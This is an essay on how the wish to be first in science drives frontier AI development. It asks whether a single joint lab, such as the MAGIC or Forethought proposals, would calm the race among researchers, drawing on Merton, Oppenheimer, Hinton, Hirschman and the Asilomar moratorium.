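# Scientific ambition and the race to be first as drivers of frontier AI development

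## What priority means in science, and what a single AI lab would change

In science, priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. It matters because most of the credit for a result goes to whoever announces it first, and a team that announces it a month later gets little. Credit here means recognition of a person's contribution by those whose opinion matters to them. When several people or teams pursue the same result, they are in a priority race, and the first to publish scoops the others.

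The habit of competing to be first may matter to the development of artificial intelligence. Many of the people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, trained as scientists in universities where careers depend on being first. Some people who think AI companies are racing too fast want governments to replace them with a single lab, because it would have no rivals to race. This argument is about competition between companies. Whether the people inside the lab would also stop racing depends on what they want and whether they could still compete for it after a merger.

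### Merton on why scientists fight over who was first

Robert K. Merton, an American sociologist, set out the standard account of priority in science in 1957. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, returned to it after reviewers of James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* had mistaken the racing it describes for a modern vice. A scientist's task is to add to knowledge, so scientists prize originality in each other's work above almost everything else. They reward it with recognition rather than ownership, because anyone may use a published result. A scientist who loses priority therefore loses most of the reward, along with the evidence of having done a scientist's job. Merton thought this explained why even modest scientists fought over priority, which vanity does not explain. Henry Cavendish and James Watt were retiring men who otherwise seldom pressed a claim, yet both became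 parties to a long dispute over who had discovered the composition of water. Friends and onlookers with nothing to gain often joined such disputes too, and argued them as matters of right and wrong.

Charles Darwin is one of Merton's cases. He had collected evidence for natural selection for twenty years when, in 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with the same idea, which Wallace had written up within a week of thinking of it. Darwin gathered documents to prove his priority and wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell about it, apologising for a "trumpery letter, influenced by trumpery feelings" and promising not to raise the matter again. The next day he wrote again that it seemed hard "that I should lose my priority of many years' standing". A few days later he told Lyell that it was miserable of him to care about priority.

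Merton attributed the shame to something else scientists learn, that they should be humble and care only about advancing knowledge. Wanting recognition then seems to taint the work, so people deny wanting it. His rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, readers can expect a priority dispute a few pages later. Jean-Martin Charcot's biographer wrote that the French physician never thought of claiming priority, but about thirty pages later described him insisting that he was the first to recognise a form of goitre. The rule is statistically weak, because Merton gave only a handful of cases without counting how often it held, and nobody remarks on biographies in which the denial is true. It is still a fair reason for caution about surveys in which AI researchers report their own motives.

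Scientists became less likely to fight over priority after 1700. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of the 36 from before 1700, the discoverers or their allies fought hard over 92 per cent. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century, 59 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth and 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton's explanation was that scientists in crowded fields had come to expect others to make the same discoveries and less often suspected theft when it happened. These figures are weak evidence of how hard scientists raced, because two teams may hurry to be first and then share the credit without a dispute.

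Priority also has a practical use, because it gives scientists a reason to publish. Many seventeenth-century scientists kept their results to themselves for fear of what Robert Boyle called "philosophical robbery". Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, persuaded them to share their results by promising to print them quickly, which would secure the author's claim. Scientists thus received credit in exchange for disclosure, and economists have since built formal models of how that exchange affects the speed and quality of research. This history gives reason to doubt that secret laboratories would cure ambition, since Boyle and his contemporaries wanted priority before journals existed and hid their work because of it.

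### Four motives that look alike

A researcher who works through the night to beat another lab may want credit, the answer to a scientific question, money, or a role in history. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would satisfy each.

Researchers who want credit need someone whose judgment they respect to know who did the work, though a dozen peers or a single director can be enough. Those who are curious need only the answer, and will often be satisfied if someone else finds it. Those who want money need to be first only if their pay depends on it, for instance when they hold shares in a company whose value rests on its lead. The wish to shape history is the hardest motive to distinguish from the wish for credit, since people who want to change the world usually like others to know about it. The difference becomes clearer when the work is secret. A researcher who wants to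 affect how AI turns out can be content with influence that nobody hears of, but such influence is worth little to one who wants applause. Researchers who want to shape history may still hurry, because others may make the important choices before them.

Merton would have resisted separating these motives too sharply. He thought that joy in discovery and the wish for recognition came from the same commitment to knowledge, and that the greater a scientist's joy in a discovery, the more it hurt to learn that someone else had made it first. The distinctions still matter for a merger, because an employer can offer money under almost any rules but can offer public fame only if it lets people publish.

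Most of these motives appear in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, a 2026 news report on researchers who move between AI companies. Some received offers that were hard to refuse. Others wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock-market listing, or feared that AI would soon do their work and end their bargaining power. Top researchers also said they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A recruiter attributed the moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world". However, the recruiter sees people who are open to offers, and they may care more about pay and position than colleagues who stay do.

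### A few companies and one pool of researchers

In late 2026 a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, with China at 15 and the European Union at 5. The companies compete for customers while investing in one another and hiring from the same small pool of people. Axios reported that in one month of 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly to return to OpenAI and work on AI that helps to improve its successors. The peers who can give a researcher credit therefore work at rival firms, even though those firms leave much of their work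 unpublished and keep some of their strongest models for internal use.

A dispute over credit in September 2026 illustrates how priority works in this setting. OpenAI announced that an internal model, stronger than its public GPT-6 Astra, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The problem carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company began work on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI spent millions of dollars and ran roughly 10,000 AI agents. *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that the result took 88 hours.

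Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for about a year, without official backing from either employer. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had learned of a line of research from them and then raced to pursue it. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked for Anthropic. Their accounts of the conversations differ. Within days, according to The Pioneer, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage their subject.

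OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the motive was curiosity about whether its own system "could do it too." The company said it would not claim the prize money and presented the proof as a sign of how quickly its systems were improving. Curiosity may well have played a part, but OpenAI spent millions within days of a rumour about a competitor, so it probably also cared about who was first.

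The episode is limited evidence about the pace of AI development. OpenAI already had the model when it heard the rumour of a rival's success, and the rumour changed only which problems OpenAI used the model on. The case therefore doesn't show whether the wish to be first also speeds up capabilities research, the work meant to make AI systems able to do more. A merger would have removed only part of the quarrel. Inside a single lab, nobody could have objected to Alpöge as a competitor's employee, but someone would still have had to decide whose names went on the paper.

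### What a joint lab would be

A joint lab is a single organisation, run by one or several governments, that would replace the rival developers at the frontier of AI. Proposals often invoke CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva funded by a group of mostly European governments, but people apply the comparison to schemes that have little in common. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, urged scientists to organise an institutional response to the Navier–Stokes affair, which is different from merging AI companies. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for a partnership of mid-sized economies that would build its own frontier models, which would add another competitor. They hope to "call home" leading researchers with good salaries and the chance to work on "civilization-defining questions", which appeals to the wish to shape history.

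*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint lab in the full sense. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere else and enforce the ban by capping the computing power that anyone outside could use to train a model. The lab's staff would first try to build provably safe systems that match existing ones, and would stop building if they failed. Scientists would work in separate compartments, under background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and noncompetes, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for a set time. The lab would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy, Miotti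 and Dennis expect resources, cutting-edge research, funding and reputation to attract the best people in the world. Reputation is an odd item on that list, because a scientist under those rules could tell very few people about their work.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative sketch from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of democracies own the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. It would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The monopoly is meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. But researchers who want to build the most capable system in the world would see the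 larger runs more as an opportunity than a restraint. Forethought expects that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and thinks international backing could help persuade them to join and accept arduous security.

Both designs lean heavily towards secrecy. A secret joint lab would keep its methods inside and release only what its managers approved. An open one would publish its research under its researchers' names, as CERN does. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Hausenloy and colleagues take CERN as a model for concentrating equipment in one place, but they point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, for secrecy. An open lab would keep Oldenburg's exchange of credit for disclosure, and might also keep the rush to publish. Researchers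 in a secret lab would have to find an audience among their colleagues there or have none.

### Where the answers part

People disagree about whether the wish to be first pushes AI capabilities forward, and whether a single joint lab would remove that push. Some think it would make both researchers and their employers less eager to be first. Others expect ambitious staff to press on inside the lab, publish regardless, or leave. Still others doubt that individual ambition sets the pace at all, in which case curbing it through a merger would do little to slow progress. The disagreement comes down to five points.

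1. Whether the prize for being first survives a merger. With no rival developer left, nobody outside could scoop the lab, but two teams inside could still scoop each other. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of up to nine coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, and Forethought for several contractors. Either arrangement could keep the rivals and change only who pays them.

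2. What researchers want. A merger would do most to people who race for credit against other companies. It would do little about curiosity, and for anyone who wants to shape history the world's only frontier lab would be the one place worth working.

3. Whether secrecy removes credit. It shuts out the public and most of the profession. Colleagues, directors and ministers would still know who had done what, and for some researchers they may be the audience that counts.

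4. Whether insiders restrain or escalate. The scientists who know a dangerous technology best may be the first to urge caution, or the first to ask for a more powerful version. Governments that had closed every other lab would have few independent experts to check them against.

5. Whether researchers can and do leave when an employer holds them back, meaning that it stops or delays work, publication or release that they want to pursue. In 2026 a sought-after researcher in that position has several other employers to choose from. A joint lab with a working ban behind it would leave almost none, at least in the countries that had signed, though the noncompetes in the MAGIC plan suggest that its designers expected some people to look.

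## The case that one lab would calm the race among researchers

Supporters of a joint lab argue that AI researchers hurry because they have rivals. A company that holds a model back for another month of tests gives its competitors a month to overtake it, so its researchers hurry even when they would rather not. In a lab without competitors, the same delay would only postpone the model by a month. Managers could promote people for finding a fault in a model instead of for finishing first. Researchers could show unfinished work to people who now work at other firms and might scoop them. On this view, scientists could stay just as ambitious but would work more slowly and carefully, because they would gain little from speed.

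*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) makes this case for the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Miotti also proposed with Hausenloy and Dennis. It proposes that MAGIC's staff study how to control very powerful systems "without getting locked into a dangerous race to godlike AI". Hausenloy and colleagues explain that connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more capable and easier to sell, so in a race, developers who accept the risk win customers from those who do not. MAGIC's staff would have instructions to build powerful models as safely as possible, even if that took longer. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's plan for a US-led group of democracies, suggests that the "breathing space" from a monopoly could matter a great deal once AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, even if each pause lasted only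 a few months.

By October 2026, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that he called one of them the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The plan would merge the main labs, or pass their frontier research through one body that supplied models to the participating countries. Altman preferred an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Hassabis had suggested a CERN for AI years earlier, but in July 2026 he proposed only a standards body, to which companies could voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release.

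A joint lab might still have rivals, depending on who joins it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western developers, which would leave China out. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead enough to allow a pause without losing it. It might also prompt China to pool its own, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. MAGIC would avoid the problem with a worldwide ban, but Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside how to get governments to agree to one.

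Even among Western developers, Forethought expects less racing after a merger but "maybe not a lot less". Governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, because they can gain by exposing faults in one another's systems and by publishing safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals. A single lab would not have those reasons. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

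### What the proposals offer researchers

Hausenloy and colleagues treat researchers as talent to attract and a security risk to manage. They never discuss who would get credit for a discovery, or whether staff would still want to make it first. Forethought comes closer by acknowledging that there "could still be some racing between teams" in a single project, but its discussion of race dynamics doesn't cover what those teams would be racing for. The draft treaty in Forethought's later plan has terms on votes, profits and the ownership of intellectual property, but none on authorship or publication. The claim that the same people would behave differently in a joint lab is therefore mostly inferred from how companies behave under competition.

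MAGIC's secrecy rules would also make it hard for researchers to share results. Hausenloy and colleagues defend the rules with the example of the lab finding a way to get a large model's performance from a much smaller one while trying to make AI easier to understand. Anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. But they concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could be inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

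Some of MAGIC's scientists might still win public recognition. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the lab's first products to be scientific advances that build on AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction system that earned John Jumper his share of a Nobel Prize. The lab would release these advances after checking that they were safe. Although Hausenloy and colleagues do not make this point, a researcher who wanted recognition would then have good reason to work on medicine instead of more powerful general-purpose systems, which is the kind of shift that supporters of a joint lab hope for.

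The plans for a European "CERN for AI" cover staffing in more detail, although their institution would compete with American companies instead of replacing them. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) budgets for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. It also proposes attracting researchers with computing power and with famous scientists in charge. According to the paper, academics have left for companies largely because they want to test ideas at a scale that universities cannot afford. A joint lab could let them do that without any rival to beat, but it would have to allow the large experiments that a slower pace might rule out. Most of the European institution's research would be open, but teams working on models beyond set risk thresholds would work under tight security, so the researchers nearest the frontier would be able to publish the least.

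In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how the same institution would choose and fund its work. They complain that universities' emphasis on publication metrics hinders collaboration between disciplines. The institution's programme directors would spend three months developing a plan and defending it before experts, and then have wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. At least 25 per cent of spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour.

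A reserved budget of this kind is a practical way for a joint lab to reward safety work. Petropoulos and colleagues want it because they expect that, without it, money and people would drift "toward quick wins and immediate applications". The lab they propose would have competitors, which might explain some of the drift. But directors and ministers like quick results too, so a lab with no competitors would probably need a reserved budget as well.

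### A thousand signatures for a slower pace

The best recent evidence that researchers would welcome a calmer race is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They did not ask for a pause, but wanted the government to make sure that slowing down would be possible later if the technology advanced faster than its makers could keep up, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

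Their reasoning closely resembles the case for a joint lab. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. *Pacing the Frontier* says that society may then need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone sees a possible need to coordinate, knows that the others see it, and knows that the others know this too.

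The list includes senior people with a say over the pace, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If they feel pushed to go faster than they would like, part of the hurry probably comes from rivalry between employers, and a merger would remove that part.

The signatures are much weaker evidence about how anyone would behave after a merger. Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter, so signing risked little, and it committed nobody to work differently. The signatories also selected themselves. Nobody counted the colleagues who read the statement and declined, and the list includes strategists and safety staff as well as the people who build the models. A thousand signatures show that the opinion is common enough to be respectable inside these companies, but not that most capabilities researchers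 hold it.

A researcher can also sign and keep working at full speed, because they want all the labs to slow down but would rather race than be the only one to slow. According to Huxiu, Altman took much the same position when he told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for others to agree.

How such a researcher would behave in a joint lab depends on whether they would rather pull ahead while others held back or have everyone slow down. If they prefer a general slowdown, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and will slow down once they trust the others to do so. If they prefer to pull ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They still have reason to sign, because they prefer a general slowdown to a general race, but they will take any chance to get ahead that the new arrangement leaves open, perhaps at the expense of another team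 in the same building. Since both kinds of researcher have reason to sign, signing doesn't reveal which preference a researcher has.

The statement addresses pressure on companies and countries, but not scientists' desire for credit for a discovery. It is also possible to accept its diagnosis without supporting a merger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom" but would keep the companies separate. Outside evaluators would work inside each one with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to compete over safety, which requires several companies. A joint lab would have an advantage here, because its management could order a slowdown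 without checking whether rivals had kept their word. Amodei needs the evaluators largely because separate companies cannot take that on trust.

### Researchers who put pressure on their employers

Some researchers have gone beyond signing and pressed their companies to accept regulation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent-auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

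It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI told Curi that its policy follows from what it sees in its own technology, and executives were also responding to a public backlash against AI. Staff who describe their own influence may exaggerate it. That influence had limits in any case, since OpenAI fired three employees in the same week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Someone can also support a law that would bind every company and still work as fast as ever until it passes. Curi notes that companies let their top researchers "share triumphs, trash rivals" and comment on the AI race on X, so the people asking for rules may also enjoy winning.

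Researchers' influence also depends on the competition that a merger would end. Elite researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such people. A joint lab would be the only lawful employer at the frontier, so it would have much less to fear if researchers threatened to leave. They could still argue with their managers, and governments might listen to them, but they would have lost their strongest bargaining tool. Anyone who expects cautious scientists to restrain a joint lab has to explain what other leverage they would have.

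Jacob Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence than a signature because it meant giving up his job. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and in September 2026 he decided to leave the industry. Digital Journal's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in the race to develop AI that can improve itself. Changing employers had not settled his objection, which fits the view that the problem lies more in the race between companies than in any one of them. But this is a single case, and quitting over the race does not show that he would have been content in a joint lab.

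Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while they were still at Anthropic, according to Curi. They may have hoped to do more good from inside, or thought that someone else would build the technology anyway. A joint lab formed from today's companies would employ the people who stayed, including some who share Coxon's fears and others who never thought of leaving.

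## The case that ambitious researchers would keep pushing

A merger would change who employs the people building frontier AI, but they would mostly be the same people. If they work hard because they want to solve a problem, or to be remembered for solving it, they would still want that in the joint lab. Ending the competition between companies would then calm executives and investors more than scientists. Even a small group of elite researchers who kept asking for the next experiment might shape attitudes across a lab of thousands, because such researchers are scarce and colleagues follow their lead.

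### The pull of the problem

The best-known description of this pull comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In 1954 he faced a hearing over his clearance to see classified information. His accusers said, among other things, that he had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of his testimony.

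In October 1949, a few weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer's committee advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. He told the hearing that the members had objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they thought it was impossible to make. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But Oppenheimer could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known about the better design, mostly Edward Teller's work, that had appeared by early 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He thought the same had happened with the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, another Los Alamos physicist, testified that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral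 implications only when the bomb fell on Japan.

Three days later Oppenheimer returned to the point, calling the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" but the 1951 one "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". By his account, the committee's later reports never mentioned the moral objections. If other scientists react the same way, the staff of a joint lab would find it easy to hold back while their ideas looked clumsy, and hardest just after someone had found a method that worked, which is also when a pause would matter most.

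The committee may have changed its mind for other reasons. Oppenheimer, who was accused of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, had good reason to say that a better design had won him over. President Truman had ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, so by 1951 the committee was advising on how to carry out his decision. The episode also cannot show how scientists behave without a rival, because the Soviet Union was one throughout. But that rivalry already existed in 1949, when the committee advised restraint, so it does not by itself explain why the objections faded.

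Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. At a 2015 conference at the Royal Society in London, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Echoing Oppenheimer, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A reporter standing nearby recorded the exchange in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015).

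Hinton's remark is in some ways better evidence than Oppenheimer's, because Hinton was not defending himself against accusations and did not mention a competitor. But he also said that he expected AI no sooner than 2070. He was therefore admitting that he would accept a distant danger for the sake of a discovery, which is a much weaker claim than saying he would continue if the danger were near.

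Geoffrey Hinton changed his position once he thought the danger was close. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and by then he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer when people asked about his work. He told Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he had no real regrets, because the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. According to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), in November 2026 he wanted development slowed and doubted that the chance of China getting there first justified carrying on.

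Hinton did stop, after his most important work was done, so he is a poor example of a scientist who can't be stopped. A thirty-year-old researcher with a promising idea would give up more by waiting.

According to Fortune (2023), he also consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that another researcher would have done the work if he had not. A joint lab backed by a working ban would remove that excuse, because nobody else could lawfully do the work, but it would not make the work less interesting.

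### The wish to be remembered

Curiosity was only part of what drove Hinton. In The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a profile published after he left Google, he said that he had always had to force himself to do science, unlike woodwork. There was joy in it, "but it was mostly anxiety". He came from a family of well-known researchers, and his father, an entomologist, told him that if he worked twice as hard, he might be half as good by the time he was twice his father's age. Decades after his father died in 1977, Hinton still wondered whether his father would have been entirely happy to see him do better, and a merger between companies could not remove that kind of rivalry.

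People who want to be remembered measure themselves against their predecessors and what later generations will think, so they can feel hurried even when nobody is about to scoop them. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton described a pact he made in the 1980s with Terrence Sejnowski, his co-inventor of an early neural network called the Boltzmann machine. They were convinced that they had found out how the brain works and might win a Nobel Prize for it, so they agreed to split the money if only one of them won. When Hinton won some forty years later, he offered to split it, but Sejnowski was uneasy about accepting because the prize also covered later work. They used the money to found an award for young researchers in Sejnowski's name.

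Hinton worked on neural networks for decades with few competitors and little credit from most of his field. He recalled that few good universities worked on them and that AI journals more or less refused to publish papers about them. His persistence is hard to explain if scientists push ahead only to beat one another. He may be unusual, though, since researchers who gave up on neural networks in those years are less likely to be interviewed about their work.

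People working in secret could also still be motivated by the wish to be remembered, at least if they were willing to wait for historians to open the archives. AI researchers may be less patient, because some of them expect AI systems to take over research within a few years. Anyone who expects that and wants to make a great discovery would have a reason to hurry even in a lab without competitors.

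### Push, publish or leave

A joint lab would have to hold some of these researchers back to go more slowly than today's companies. They could push from inside by arguing for a larger training run, appealing to ministers over the director's head, or presenting capabilities research as safety work. They could publish, with or without permission, or announce a result early enough that the lab would find it awkward to stop the work. They could also leave and continue elsewhere.

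In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined what people do when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty to the organisation makes them slower to leave and more inclined to complain first. An ambitious researcher would see a slower pace as a change for the worse, and could use voice by pushing from inside the lab or exit by resigning. Publishing without permission has elements of both, because the researcher stays at the lab but takes the idea outside it and appeals to an audience there.

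Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. When trucks began to compete with the Nigerian railways, the shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks. The railways lost the customers who would have complained loudest, and continued to run badly. By the same reasoning, when an organisation stops people from leaving, those who would have left stay and argue. MAGIC's rules would obstruct both departure and publication, so frustrated researchers would put more effort into changing the lab's policy.

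More effort would not necessarily bring more success. Hirschman also thought that managers listen to complaints partly because the people complaining might leave. Ambitious researchers in a joint lab would lose that threat, as cautious ones would, but they might need it less. Ministers who had paid for the lab would want results for the money and would probably listen more readily to someone who promised a breakthrough than to someone who advised another year of tests. Oppenheimer complained in 1954 that in the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, the physicist Ernest Lawrence had gone to senators instead of the Atomic Energy Commission.

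People who lose one outlet do not always turn to another, and some give up and do what they are told. Hirschman himself revised the simple picture in a 1993 essay on East Germany, where mass emigration and street protest grew together in 1989, each encouraging the other. Researchers who saw a respected colleague resign from a joint lab might likewise make bolder demands.

Loyalty to colleagues can also either restrain researchers or keep them working. In 1950 Oppenheimer wondered whether he should still chair his committee, since he had opposed a weapon that had become much of its work. Fellow physicists advised him to stick together with them and not resign, and the commission's chairman also urged him to stay. He stayed, and the committee turned to how best to proceed with the bomb. Loyalty to a joint lab might similarly persuade an ambitious researcher to accept a delay, or a worried one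 to help with work they thought unwise.

### How the argument could turn out to be wrong

If ambition moves to another outlet when it is blocked, each kind of restriction should have visible effects. After managers slow a project, more staff should lobby for faster work, even when no rival is close behind. After managers limit publication, results should leak or appear in early announcements. After either restriction, some researchers should end up starting ventures elsewhere. Anthropic's founders did this after disagreements at OpenAI, although they left over safety as well as direction.

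Researchers regularly lobby, leak and resign, so a few examples would prove little. The argument needs evidence that they do so more often after a restriction than before it, and that the people involved are the ones it held back. It would be hard to defend if most of those who resigned wanted the work to slow down or left for better pay, and harder still if researchers told to stop a line of work usually moved to another with little protest.

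Outside ventures would be the hardest of these to interpret under a joint lab, because a ban might suppress them without changing what anyone wanted. A researcher who left could still do harm from a university or a country that had not joined. The most valuable thing they could take with them would be a method for getting more from less computing power, because it would weaken any cap on the computing power available to outsiders.

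### When biologists agreed to stop

The main reply is that scientists have sometimes held back from work that was exciting and likely to make them famous. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique, and James Watson, whose memoir had made the race for the structure of DNA notorious.

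Their moratorium was voluntary, and nobody appears to have broken it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that some experiments should not be done yet.

The moratorium is good evidence against the idea that scientists can never resist a tempting problem. They stopped when the method was new, discoveries were clearly within reach, and no government had ordered them to wait. But stopping required little sacrifice of their ambition. The moratorium covered a narrow set of experiments for about seven months and left the rest of molecular biology open. Because everyone stopped together, nobody expected to lose priority by complying, and whoever made a discovery first afterwards could still publish and take the credit. Researchers competed again once the work resumed,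 and in 1977 a team racing to clone the insulin gene broke the federal safety rules that had followed Asilomar.

A joint lab could reproduce the most helpful of those conditions, since its managers could stop every team at once. But it would probably need delays much longer than seven months, and a secret lab could not promise its researchers that they could publish at the end.

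## The case that individual ambition hardly sets the pace

AI might advance almost as fast even if its researchers were less eager to be first. Researchers may be replaceable, in which case computing power, investment and the decisions of companies and governments set the pace. Or AI systems may be taking over the research, in which case human motives matter less each month. If either is true, merging labs could make researchers less eager to be first and still hardly slow AI, contrary to what both supporters and critics of a joint lab tend to assume.

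### Whether researchers are replaceable

The repeated discoveries that Merton and Barber collected suggest that scientists are often replaceable. If Darwin had died in 1857, biologists would still have read about natural selection soon afterwards, under Wallace's name. In such cases, the race determines who gets the credit and perhaps brings the discovery forward by a few months. Nobody knows how typical these cases are, though, because a collection of repeated discoveries leaves out everything that only one person found. Without Hinton and a handful of others, work on neural networks might have been delayed for years.

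AI may depend less on individuals than other sciences do, because developers can buy much of their progress. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that, across language models of many sizes, ten times as much computing power cut prediction error by about a tenth, while design choices such as the number of layers made little difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power required for a given performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power contributed even more to improvement. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's own index of capabilities in October 2026, Google credited more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI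 Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Still, halving the computing power required every eight months is fast, and people found those methods. Companies also think some of their knowledge is worth hiding. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals lack knowledge as well as computing power.

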